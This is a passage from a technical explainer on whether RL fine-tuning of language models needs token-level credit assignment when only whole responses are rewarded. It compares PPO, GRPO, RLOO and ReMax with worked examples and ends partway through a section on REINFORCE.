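# Whether language models need token-level credit assignment when only the whole response is rewarded

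## One reward for the response, many choices inside it

In reinforcement learning fine-tuning, a language model writes responses to prompts, a scorer rates them, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rated responses more probable. Developers usually do this after pre-training the model on large amounts of text and supervised training on example answers. They use it to make models follow instructions, match human preferences, and get better at mathematics and programming.

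The model writes a response one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a long number often takes several. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the sampling program draws one and appends it to the text. This repeats until the program draws an end marker or reaches a length limit. The score comes only after the response is finished. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes its two usual sources. One is a reward model, a second network that developers train on human comparisons between pairs of responses. The other is a verifier, a program that checks, for instance, whether the final number is correct. Both produce a response-level reward, which is one number for the whole response.

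A response of five hundred tokens contains five hundred choices but receives only one reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) defines credit assignment as "determining which actions are responsible for observed rewards". Token-level credit assignment means weighting each token's update according to how much that token changed the expected reward. Researchers disagree about whether the training algorithm has to do this or can give every token in a response the same weight and rely on many samples to distinguish good choices from bad ones.

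### The token-by-token decision process

*ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes text generation as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of choices made in sequence. Here x is the prompt, a₁ to a_T are the tokens of the response, and π gives the model's probabilities (the "policy").

- State: sₜ = (x, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁). This is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far.
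- Action: aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ). This is the next token, a random draw from the model's probabilities.
- Return: Gₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T. This is the total reward from the current token to the end, where rₜ is the reward for token t. (In general the formula can discount later rewards; work on language models commonly does not.)
- Value: V(s) = E[G | s]. This is the reward to expect, on average, if the current model continues from the partial response s.
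- Advantage: A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the expected return after committing to token a. It measures how much better a choice is than the average choice at that point.
- Policy gradient: ∇J = E[ Σₜ Gₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]. J is the average reward, and ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make token aₜ more probable. The formula moves the model towards each sampled token in proportion to the reward that followed.
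- Baseline: put Gₜ − b(sₜ) in place of Gₜ. Subtracting a number that depends on the partial response, and not on the token under judgement, reduces noise.

The baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one. Adding the same amount to the weight of every possible token pushes them all up together, and on average the pushes cancel. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof. A good baseline does change individual updates. Without one, a reward that is always positive pushes up the probability of every response the model samples, including bad ones, and only the size of the push varies.

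In an invented example, the prompt is "What is 15% of 80?" and a verifier gives 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else. The model opens with a phrase that has no effect on its chances. It then multiplies 80 by either 0.15, with probability ⅔, or 1.5, with probability ⅓. Each number counts as one token. The model goes on to write the right answer, 12, with probability 0.9 after 0.15 and never after 1.5. The value just before the multiplier is ⅔ × 0.9 + ⅓ × 0 = 0.6, so the token 0.15 has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.6 = +0.3 and the token 1.5 has an advantage of 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. The opening words have an advantage of zero. Writing 12 after 0.15 has an advantage of +0.1, because the model still had a one-in-ten chance of getting the answer wrong at that point.

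### The zero-reward assumption

The formulas require a reward at every token, but the scorer gives only one per response. The usual convention, which Li and colleagues follow, is to set "a reward of 0 for intermediate tokens" and give the last token the whole response-level reward R. The name for this convention, the zero-reward assumption, comes from He and colleagues.

Rewarding only the whole response is a practical convention. A person can say which of two summaries is better, and a program can check a final answer, but hardly anyone could score the third word of a summary. He and colleagues describe precise rewards for single tokens as "difficult, costly, or even infeasible" to define. If every reward before the last is zero, the return Gₜ equals R at every position, and the policy gradient multiplies each token's gradient term by the same number, apart from the baseline.

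Three papers use this reward structure to justify simplifying PPO (proximal policy optimization), long the standard algorithm for this kind of training. All three remove PPO's critic, a second network that predicts the value of each partial response and is typically about as large as the model itself. The papers use similar wording, but their inferences differ more than later summaries suggest.

Li and colleagues, who propose the algorithm ReMax, write that such tasks are "close to “single-stage” optimization problems" and infer that PPO's value function "may not be as useful here". In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduce GRPO (group relative policy optimization) and observe that "usually only the last token is assigned a reward score by the reward model". They infer that this may make it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. GRPO instead uses the average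 reward of several responses to the same question as its baseline. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue for RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) because there are "no true rewards for any intermediary tokens in the generation". They conclude that the whole response is best treated as a single action, with the prompt as the only state. This makes the task a bandit problem, in which the model makes one choice and receives one reward for it.

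A token with zero reward can still change the value, so the zeros alone don't show that values matter less. In the percentage example, the value jumps from 0.6 to 0.9 on such a token. Chess also gives its reward only at the end, but losing a queen still puts a player in a worse position. Li and colleagues' case rests on two other properties. Sampling and scoring a response is quick (usually ten seconds at most for models under seven billion parameters), and the next state is certain once the model has picked a token. They argue that a critic is useful where simulation is slow or the environment is random.

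Shao and colleagues leave open whether accurate token values would help. They also try scoring each reasoning step separately, because a single final reward "may not be sufficient and efficient" for complex mathematics. Ahmadian and colleagues treat the whole response as a single action, which is an exact description because all the randomness comes from the model's own sampling. But the mathematics also allows the same response to be treated as five hundred actions, and the choice of description does not determine which way of estimating the gradient is less noisy. Ahmadian and colleagues address that question with experiments and by arguing that the noise is already low because a pre-trained model concentrates its probability on a few tokens.

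He and colleagues argue that the assumption describes language poorly, because readers grasp the core of a response well before its last word. They still defend its use in training with a theorem about the average gradient.

### Rewards, advantages and losses

Researchers attach the phrase "token-level" to three different things, and some of the dispute comes from mixing them up.

A token-level reward is a number that a scorer gives to a single token at the moment the model generates it. A token-level advantage is a weight on that token's update, and it can differ from token to token whatever the scorer did. A loss that sums over tokens is neither of these. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

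log π(response | prompt) = Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Any method that makes a whole response more probable therefore adds up terms for its tokens. ReMax does this in one line of code, which sums the tokens' log-probabilities and multiplies the sum by a single number. Summing over tokens doesn't mean that the algorithm assigns separate credit to each one.

PPO shows that token-level advantages do not require token-level rewards. In the simplest form, which Li and colleagues give, its advantage for a token is

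A(sₜ, aₜ) ≈ rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

For every token before the last, the task reward rₜ is zero, so the token's weight is the change in the critic's prediction. In the percentage example, a perfect critic would give the opening words a weight of zero, the token 0.15 a weight of +0.3, and the closing 12 a weight of 1 − 0.9 = +0.1. Only the 1 in that subtraction comes from the scorer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the critic as a means to estimate "how good each token in the action was". A real critic is an imperfect network, and errors in its predictions carry over into the weights.

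The assumption that earlier tokens have zero reward applies only to the task reward. PPO implementations for language models commonly also subtract a small penalty at every token for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training (the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence), so earlier tokens do, strictly, have a non-zero reward. Ahmadian and colleagues consider it "not meaningful" as a reward for the token, and it doesn't measure how good the response is.

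| Method | Where the task reward falls | Update weights within one response | Loss sums over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Last token | Differ, through the critic | Yes |
| GRPO, one score per response | Last token | The same for all tokens | Yes |
| ReMax and RLOO | Last token | The same for all tokens | Yes |
| GRPO, one score per reasoning step | Last token of each step | Differ between steps | Yes |

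Papers do not always distinguish the reward from the advantage. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) describes traditional methods as ones that "assign a uniform reward to every token", but what these methods assign uniformly is the advantage. If each of T tokens received a reward c, the return would be T × c from the first token and only c from the last, so the algorithm would weight early tokens far more heavily than late ones, and with a positive c it would favour long responses. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) is more exact in saying that all positions "share a response-level advantage coefficient".

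### Three views and where they part

One view is that the response-level reward is enough because it gives the right gradient on average. Its most explicit defenders are He and colleagues. A second view is that the single final reward can stay, but tokens need their own value estimates so that the update can reflect where in the response the chance of success rose or fell. A third view is that tokens need their own rewards because, as *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) argues, a single outcome score reinforces or penalizes correct and faulty steps together.

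Much of the disagreement is about noise. Suppose an algorithm with a shared advantage uses 0.6 as its baseline in the percentage example. Every token of a correct response gets a weight of +0.4, including opening words that contributed nothing, and every token of a wrong response gets −0.6. Over many samples the errors cancel. The opening words appear in correct responses 60 per cent of the time, so their average weight is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0, which is their true advantage. The token 0.15 leads to a correct answer nine times in ten, so its average weight is 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.3, also its true advantage. With only four samples, though, the estimate could be badly off. Defenders of the shared advantage argue that it is right on average, while critics object that it takes many samples to get near that average. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) reports that PPO mostly leads GRPO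 when each update uses few responses and that GRPO catches up as batches grow, which fits both positions.

The views also differ on how far a proof about the gradient formula applies to the programs people run. GRPO divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in its group and averages the loss over the length of each response. PPO limits the size of its updates and often replaces part of the observed reward with the critic's guesses, which reduces noise but adds error when the guesses are wrong. Each of these steps departs from the formula in the list above, so researchers have to check whether it matters.

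Ahmadian and colleagues found that modelling partial responses was unnecessary, but the responses they studied were short. On one dialogue dataset, their RLOO-trained models averaged about 60 tokens and the PPO-trained model about 16. Shao and colleagues capped responses at 1,024 tokens. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, gives an average of roughly 23,000 tokens for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on a 2025 mathematics competition, and about 131,000 tokens over 64 turns for agents that repaired software in one set-up. Zhang calls the shared advantage "a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter trajectories".

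Agent tasks also lack the two properties that the argument for ReMax relied on. The next state is uncertain, because a web page or a test run can return something the model could not predict. An episode with dozens of tool calls is also unlikely to finish in ten seconds. When all actions in a failed episode share one advantage, a wrong tool call at the third turn gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it.

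## How PPO, GRPO, ReMax and RLOO turn one score into token updates

All four algorithms compute a weight for every token, which an optimizer uses to adjust the model's parameters. They differ mainly in what they subtract from the score to get the weight. PPO subtracts a critic's prediction, which varies from token to token. GRPO, ReMax and RLOO subtract one number for the whole response, which they calculate from other responses to the same prompt.

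### PPO

In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed PPO on simulated robots and Atari games. It was later used on language models, where one round works as follows.

1. The model writes a response to each prompt, and the program stores the probability of every token it sampled.
2. The scorer rates each response. The program puts the score on the last token and usually subtracts a KL penalty at every token.
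3. The critic predicts the value of every partial response.
4. The program combines the rewards and the predictions into an advantage for each token.
5. The optimizer updates the model, often with several passes over the same batch.
6. The optimizer also updates the critic, to bring its predictions closer to the rewards that followed.

Step 4 uses generalized advantage estimation (GAE), a formula from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. It starts from PPO's simplest advantage, the change in the critic's prediction across one token, written here as δₜ:

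δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The advantage adds up these changes from the current token to the end, and shrinks each later one by a further factor of λ (lambda), a setting between 0 and 1:

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

V is zero after the last token because no reward remains. The original formula also has a discount factor for delayed rewards, which Ahmadian and colleagues describe as 1 in PPO for language models.

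The same formula is a weighted average of several estimates. The first uses the critic's prediction for everything after the next token, the second for everything after the next two tokens, and so on up to the last, which uses the actual reward instead of a prediction. Replacing part of the observed reward with the critic's prediction is called bootstrapping. A small λ puts most of the weight on the short-range estimates, so it bootstraps heavily. At λ = 1, only the observed reward remains, and the critic serves only as a baseline.

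Step 5 needs a safeguard, because the model changes between passes while the batch stays the same. PPO tracks the policy ratio ρₜ, which is the token's probability under the model now, divided by its probability when the model sampled it. The optimizer then maximizes the average over tokens of

min( ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aₜ )

where "clip" holds the ratio within the stated limits and ε is typically around 0.2. Take a token with a positive advantage and a probability of 0.50 at sampling. When its probability passes 0.60, the ratio passes 1.2, the expression stops growing, and the token contributes no more gradient in that round. A token with a negative advantage and the same starting probability stops contributing below 0.40. The minimum matters when an update has gone the wrong way: if the probability of the good token has fallen to 0.30, the gradient still pushes it back up.

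Clipping limits how far updates move the policy without changing the advantage, though it can bias the gradient. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that 0 was a random policy and 1 was the best result, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. The networks were tiny and started from random parameters, so this result is weak evidence of how much a pre-trained language model needs clipping.

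In step 6, the critic learns by regression. Its target at each position is its old prediction plus a GAE advantage, which can be computed with its own λ. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* sets that λ to 1, so the target at every position is the final reward. Long partial responses rarely repeat, so the critic can learn their values only by generalizing from similar texts.

### What PPO credits at different settings of lambda

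Suppose a response has three tokens: an opening word, a choice of method, and the answer. The answer is correct, so the response earns a reward of 1. The critic predicts 0.2 before the opening word, 0.2 before the method and 0.7 before the answer. Without the KL penalty, the changes δ are 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 for the opening word, 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 for the method and 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 for the answer.

| Setting | Opening word | Method | Answer |
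|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| λ = 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| λ = 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

With λ = 1, each token gets the final reward minus the prediction just before it. The opening word gets 0.8 although it didn't change the prediction, because its credit includes the gains from later tokens. With λ = 0, each token gets only the change in the prediction across that token, so the opening word gets nothing and the method gets the most. For the opening word, the one-token estimate is 0, the two-token estimate is 0.5 and the full-length estimate is 0.8. With λ = 0.95, GAE weights these estimates by 0.05, 0.0475 and 0.9025, which gives 0.75. These weights are close to those at λ = 1, where only the full-length estimate counts.

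Now suppose the model chose the same method but got the answer wrong, for a reward of 0. The last change becomes 0 − 0.7 = −0.7. With λ = 0, the method keeps its weight of +0.5 and only the answer gets a negative weight. With λ = 1, the weights are −0.2, −0.2 and −0.7, so the update makes a good method less probable.

If the critic is accurate, the two settings agree on average, just as a shared advantage is right on average. After this method the answer is right seven times in ten, so at λ = 1 the method's average weight is 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.5, which is the weight λ = 0 assigns every time. The information about a token comes from the outcomes of many responses at λ = 1 and from the critic at λ = 0. This is why the GAE paper by Schulman and colleagues says that a λ below 1 introduces bias "only when the value function is inaccurate".

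At λ = 1, PPO's token weights differ within a response only because the critic's baseline differs from token to token. Every token still shares the same final reward, as in RLOO, so a critic alone does not give PPO much token-level credit assignment in any single response.

The three-token example also hides how much the length of a response matters. At λ = 0.95, the weight on later changes halves about every 14 tokens. A surprise at the end of a response reaches a token 200 places earlier with a weight of about 0.00004. In a long response, the early tokens are then almost entirely at the mercy of the critic. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* follows an earlier algorithm, VAPO, in adjusting λ to the length H of the response:

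λ = 1 − 1/(αH)

With α = 0.5 and 1,000 tokens, λ is 0.998. Even at the first token, the full-length estimate, which uses the actual reward, has a weight of about 0.14, and this weight hardly changes as responses get longer. With α = 1.5, the weight is about 0.51.

### GRPO

Shao and colleagues keep PPO's clipped objective and replace the critic with a group of responses.

1. For each question, the model writes G responses. The DeepSeekMath experiments used 64.
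2. The scorer rates each one, which gives the rewards R₁ to R_G.
3. The program gives every token of response i the same advantage, Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R), where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the group.
4. The optimizer maximizes PPO's clipped expression, averaged over the tokens of each response and then over the group.

PPO usually subtracts a KL penalty from the reward. Shao and colleagues instead subtracted it in the objective, with a coefficient of 0.04, so the advantage depends only on the scores. They also updated the model only once on each batch. During that update, the model is still the one that wrote the responses, so every policy ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect.

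Many later users modify the method. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains models to solve mathematics problems using code, drops the KL penalty and raises the upper clipping limit so that the probabilities of unlikely tokens can increase more.

### RLOO

RLOO also draws several responses to each prompt. After the scorer has rated them, the program subtracts a KL penalty for the whole response from each score. It then compares each response with the average of the others:

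Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards) / (k − 1)

where k is the number of responses. The update multiplies this advantage by the gradient of the log-probability of the whole response, and averages over the k responses. In the version that Ahmadian and colleagues present, there is no policy ratio and no clipping. They compare the baseline to a value function without parameters, which the program estimates afresh at every training step.

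A response's own reward stays out of its baseline because the baseline must not depend on the response being scored. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that leaving it out keeps the gradient estimate "exactly unbiased", meaning its average over many samples equals the true gradient.

For a group of k responses, the RLOO advantage equals k/(k − 1) × (Rᵢ − mean(R)), where mean(R) includes the response's own reward. Subtracting this mean instead of the mean of the other responses therefore shrinks every weight by the same factor, which is ¾ for a group of four, and doesn't favor any response. The main difference between GRPO's advantage and RLOO's is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

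### ReMax

ReMax gets its baseline from one extra response. The model first writes a response in the usual way, by random draws. It then writes another to the same prompt by greedy decoding, which means taking the most probable token at every step. The scorer rates both, and every token of the sampled response gets the advantage

A = R(sampled response) − R(greedy response)

ReMax trains only on the sampled response. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains that the name combines REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient algorithm, with argmax, which picks the most probable token. The greedy response depends on the prompt and the model's parameters but not on which response the model sampled, so using its reward as the baseline also leaves the average gradient unchanged.

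*One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) writes RLOO and ReMax as sums over tokens, and the two formulas differ only in the number they subtract. In current software, choosing between algorithms can mean changing one setting. *SPPO* (2026) prints the command for its ReMax comparison runs, which starts the PPO program of the training library verl and sets the "advantage estimator" to ReMax. The command also splits each batch of 256 prompts into mini-batches of 128, which the original description of ReMax does not call for. An algorithm's name in a results table therefore often specifies only the advantage formula, while clipping, the number of updates per batch and the KL penalty can vary independently.

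### One group of four responses

Suppose the model writes four responses to a prompt, and a verifier gives them rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. ReMax needs only one sampled response per prompt, but its formula applies to each of the four.

| Method | Every token of the correct response | Every token of each wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| RLOO | +1 | −0.33 |
| ReMax, greedy response wrong | +1 | 0 |
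| ReMax, greedy response correct | 0 | −1 |

For GRPO, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct response gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. This standard deviation follows the formula in *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Sheng and Zheng, 2025), which divides the sum of squared deviations by the group size. Dividing by the group size minus one, as statisticians often do, would give advantages of 1.5 and −0.5. For RLOO, the correct response has a baseline of 0 because the others all failed, and each wrong response has a baseline of ⅓.

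GRPO and RLOO update the model in the same direction on this group, since both weight the correct response three times as heavily as a wrong one, but GRPO takes a larger step. This matters when the batch contains other prompts, because the difference in step size depends on how many responses are correct. If two of the four responses had been correct, GRPO would assign +1 and −1 and RLOO +0.67 and −0.67. GRPO's weights would then be 1.5 times RLOO's, compared with 1.73 times in the original group. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore changes how much one prompt counts relative to another, which is itself a source of bias.

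With ReMax, the model learns only from correct sampled responses when the greedy response is wrong, and only from wrong ones when the greedy response is correct. The average gradient is the same in both cases, because raising the probability of the correct responses to a prompt means lowering that of the wrong ones.

None of these numbers depends on what is inside the response, so when a response uses the right method and goes wrong only in its last line, the method gets the same penalty as the mistake. PPO with λ = 0, by contrast, gave the method in the failed three-token response above a weight of +0.5.

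### What each algorithm must store and generate

According to Ahmadian and colleagues, PPO has to load up to four models at once: the model being trained, the reference model for the KL penalty, the reward model and the critic. *OpenRLHF* (2024), which describes an open-source training framework, treats fitting these four onto GPUs with limited memory as a central design problem. The critic needs more memory than the reward or reference model because it is also trained, so its gradients and the optimizer's running statistics have to be stored for every parameter. OpenRLHF can save some memory by merging models, for instance the critic with the reward model.

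GRPO, RLOO and ReMax have no critic, and when the task allows it, they can also run without a reward model or a reference model. A verifier can replace the reward model, and a run without a KL penalty needs no reference model. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which trains on mathematics with a GRPO variant, checks only whether the answer is correct and omits the KL penalty. The only large network left in such a setup is the model being trained, and adding a critic of equal size would roughly double the memory the optimizer needs.

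| Method | Extra trained network | Responses per prompt | Responses it trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Critic | At least 1 | All |
| GRPO | None | At least 2 (64 in DeepSeekMath) | All |
| RLOO | None | At least 2 | All |
| ReMax | None | 1 sampled and 1 greedy | The sampled one |

The critic-free methods need more responses per prompt than PPO. With a budget of 1,024 responses per update, PPO can cover 1,024 prompts, ReMax can cover 512, and GRPO in groups of 64 can cover 16. Half of ReMax's responses serve only as baselines. Ahmadian and colleagues cite this as their reason for preferring RLOO, which trains on every response and also uses it in the baseline for the others.

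Which of these drawbacks matters more depends on the task. When responses are short, generating a few more is easier than adding a second large network. For an agent that makes dozens of tool calls, each extra response is an entire episode, and the program must be able to restart from the same starting point to form a group. A critic doesn't need these restarts because it can evaluate a single episode without comparing it to others.

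### How each baseline goes wrong

In PPO, a poorly initialised critic can reverse the sign of an update. If it predicts 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3 for the correct three-token response, instead of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.7, the weights with λ = 0 become +0.4, −0.3 and +0.7. The negative weight makes the method less probable, even though choosing it contributed most to the answer. More data doesn't help while the critic makes these predictions, because every response carries the same error. In the GAE paper, Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than noise because it can lead training to a poor result even with unlimited samples.

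With λ = 1, the same faulty critic gives +0.8, +0.4 and +0.7. These weights are noisier than they need to be but correct on average, because the predictions act only as a baseline. A high λ protects against a bad critic but gives up most of what a good critic could contribute. The alternative is to train the critic before using it to train the model. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* does this in its mathematics runs, and also gives the critic the reference answer and a worked solution, neither of which the model receives. PPO's results in those runs therefore apply to a critic that had considerable help.

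GRPO and RLOO learn nothing from a prompt when every response in its group earns the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. In this case GRPO's formula would divide zero by zero, so *AgentMath* adds a small constant to the standard deviation. Such groups are common when problems are very easy or very hard for the model. If it solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, all the responses in a group of four fail with a probability of 0.81. A group of 64 lowers that probability to 0.04 but requires generating sixteen times as many responses. RLOO's estimate remains unbiased, but these groups waste computation on the hardest problems, where a single success would be the most informative.

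*Reasoning Curriculum* uses a filter from DAPO, a popular modification of GRPO, that keeps a group only if it has at least one correct and one incorrect response. This prevents groups with no training signal from diluting the batch, but generating them still takes compute. PPO can still learn from the prompts behind these groups. For example, if the critic predicts 0.05 and the response fails, each token gets a small negative weight.

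Nearly equal rewards cause a related problem for GRPO when a reward model gives graded scores. Suppose four responses earn 0.501, 0.500, 0.500 and 0.500. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives weights of +1.73 and −0.58, the same as if one response had been right and the other three wrong. RLOO would assign weights of about +0.001 and −0.0003. GRPO therefore makes a full-sized update based on a difference that may be only reward model error, while RLOO makes almost no update.

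ReMax uses the reward of one greedy response as its baseline, so the noise in its updates depends on whether that response succeeds. A good baseline lies close to the average reward, but with a verifier the greedy response can only score 0 or 1. Suppose sampled responses to a prompt succeed a quarter of the time. With the true average of 0.25 as the baseline, the average squared advantage, a rough measure of the noise in the update, is 0.19. It rises only to 0.25 if the greedy response fails, but to 0.75 if it succeeds, which is four times the 0.19 from the true average. The greedy baseline adds the most noise when the greedy result is unusual for the prompt. If the model solves a prompt nine times in ten, the average squared advantage is 0.09 with the true average as the baseline, 0.10 with a correct greedy response and 0.90 with a wrong one.

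Huang and colleagues derive the single baseline per prompt that minimizes the variance of the gradient. It is an average of the rewards, weighted by the squared size of each response's gradient, so responses that would move the parameters further have more influence. Even the exact average reward is therefore not quite the best baseline, and neither a greedy response nor a plain group mean accounts for gradient size.

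## The view that response-level rewards are enough

The goal of reinforcement learning fine-tuning is a higher average score for complete responses. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write this objective as

J = E[R(y)]

where y is a response that the model samples and R(y) is its score. No term in the formula refers to a single token, and on reasoning tasks, as *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, an outcome reward for the entire response is typically all there is.

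If R(y) defines the goal, and a program can compute from R(y) alone which way to move the parameters, then training doesn't require knowing each token's value. Ahmadian and colleagues argued this in 2024 for summaries and short dialogue responses, mostly with experiments. In 2025, He and colleagues extended the argument to tasks in which individual tokens have their own, unobservable rewards.

### The whole response as a single action

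Once the model has picked a token, the next state is certain, so Ahmadian and colleagues treat the whole response as one action. The gradient is then

∇J = E[ R(y) ∇log π(y | x) ]

This formula, when expanded over tokens, multiplies every token's gradient term by the same R(y). A program therefore makes the same update whether it treats a 500-token response as one action or as 500 actions, provided it uses the same weight throughout. *GPG* (2025) gives a policy gradient theorem for segments of any length, from a single token to the whole response. It suggests splitting the text at special markers, such as those around tool calls. The choice of split points affects the update only if the algorithm gives the segments different weights.

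The formula holds even when the next state is uncertain. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) derives it for environments that respond randomly. The probability of an episode is a product of the model's probabilities and the environment's, and the environment's factors drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on the model's parameters. So a single final score also gives the right gradient on average for an agent whose web searches return unpredictable pages, though the unpredictability makes each estimate noisier.

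A critic is usually used to reduce noise, and Ahmadian and colleagues tested how much of a problem that noise was. They trained Llama-7B on dialogue data with PPO and set λ to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The model reached lower rewards at lower values of λ and did best at λ = 1, which uses no bootstrapping, though this result depends on the critic they trained. They conclude that the noise was already low, so replacing observed rewards with the critic's predictions added bias for no benefit.

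Their main experiments fine-tuned Pythia-6.9B on a summarization dataset and on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, and Llama-7B on the dialogues. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with reference responses, and the table gives the percentage that won. It includes direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model or any sampling during training.

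| Method | Baseline | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | Average of the other three | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | The other response | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE | Running average of all rewards | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Critic | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | Critic | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
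| DPO | None | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

The most useful comparison is between the two middle methods, REINFORCE and vanilla policy gradient. Vanilla policy gradient is PPO with λ = 1 and without clipping or the policy ratio, so the two methods differ mainly in their baselines. REINFORCE subtracts the same number for every prompt and token, while vanilla policy gradient subtracts a critic's prediction for each partial response. REINFORCE's win rates were higher by 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points, and it earned higher scores from the reward model on test prompts. With about 1,000 test prompts, chance can produce a gap of four points between equally good models, so the win rates are best read as a tie. A tie still favours REINFORCE, which is simpler because it doesn't need a second network as a critic.

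RLOO's lead over PPO is much larger but harder to interpret. RLOO also has a better baseline and more data per prompt, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the lead comes from treating the response as one action. The PPO model that scored 32.0 also wrote responses averaging only 16 tokens, so its score probably reflects a failed training run more than the potential of token values.

Ahmadian and colleagues note that they did not study intermediate rewards. Their argument depends on the premise that intermediate tokens have no true rewards. Readers who think some words in a response are better than others may reject that premise.

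### The Trajectory Policy Gradient Theorem

He and colleagues reject it. They suppose that every token has a true reward, r₁ to r_T, that no scorer can observe, and that the response-level reward R is the sum of these. They prove, in the Trajectory Policy Gradient Theorem, that training under the zero-reward assumption leaves the average gradient unchanged. The proof has three steps, given here without a discount factor.

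**Step 1: the policy gradient for text (Lemma 1).** Each token's gradient term gets a weight equal to the reward still to come:

∇J = E[ Σₜ Q(sₜ, aₜ) ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

A program can't compute Q here, because it depends on the true rewards, which are unknown.

**Step 2: adding a term that depends only on the prefix (Lemma 2).** Take any number c(sₜ) that depends on the prompt and the tokens before t, and on nothing later. Adding it to Q, like subtracting a baseline, leaves the average gradient as it was, because for a given sₜ the number is a constant and

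Σₐ π(a | sₜ) ∇log π(a | sₜ) = Σₐ ∇π(a | sₜ) = ∇1 = 0

**Step 3: choosing the past rewards as that term (Theorem 1).** Let c(sₜ) = r₁ + … + rₜ₋₁, the rewards that the response has earned before token t. The past rewards plus the expected future rewards make the expected total, so

∇J = E[ Σₜ E[R | sₜ, aₜ] ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The token rewards no longer appear in the formula. The weight on a token is now the average score of all responses that begin with the same text up to and including that token.

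A training program usually has only one of those responses, with one score R. That response is a fair draw from the responses that share its first token, and also from those that share its first two tokens, and so on to the end. R is therefore an unbiased estimate of the weight at every position at once. Putting R in place of each inner average gives Corollary 1:

∇J = E[ Σₜ R ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

GRPO, ReMax and RLOO all use this formula, with a baseline and other additions. He et al. admit that giving every token the same weight looks wrong for a task with token rewards. But although R includes the rewards from before token t, their contribution cancels out over many responses, leaving only the rewards that token t could still affect.

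The theorem also covers methods with a critic, if the critic is perfect. Counting past rewards adds the same amount to the expected return after token t and to the value just before it, so the advantage doesn't change. He and colleagues propose an algorithm, TRePO, that follows from the formula when the prefix value is used as a baseline.

The match would no longer hold with a discount factor γ below 1. If a program uses the standard undiscounted form of step 1 but discounts the rewards, the weight at token t in the final formula is multiplied by 1/γᵗ⁻¹. With γ = 0.99, token 500 would count about 150 times as much as the first token. He et al. point out that a discount is meant to do the reverse, and they take this as a reason to keep γ at 1.

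### What was known before

*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced the update that Corollary 1 justifies, as part of the REINFORCE family of algorithms for small networks whose units produce random outputs. After each trial, the algorithm changes every parameter in proportion to the reward minus a baseline, multiplied by the derivative of the log-probability of the output. Williams proved that if all parameters share a learning rate and the baseline does not depend on the output, the average change is proportional to the gradient of the expected reward.

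He then extended the result to episodes of k steps with a single reward r at the end. The proof imagines k copies of the network, one for each step, which all share the same parameters. An episode then becomes one pass through a larger network, and the earlier theorem applies to it. The update is

Δw = α(r − b) Σₜ e(t)

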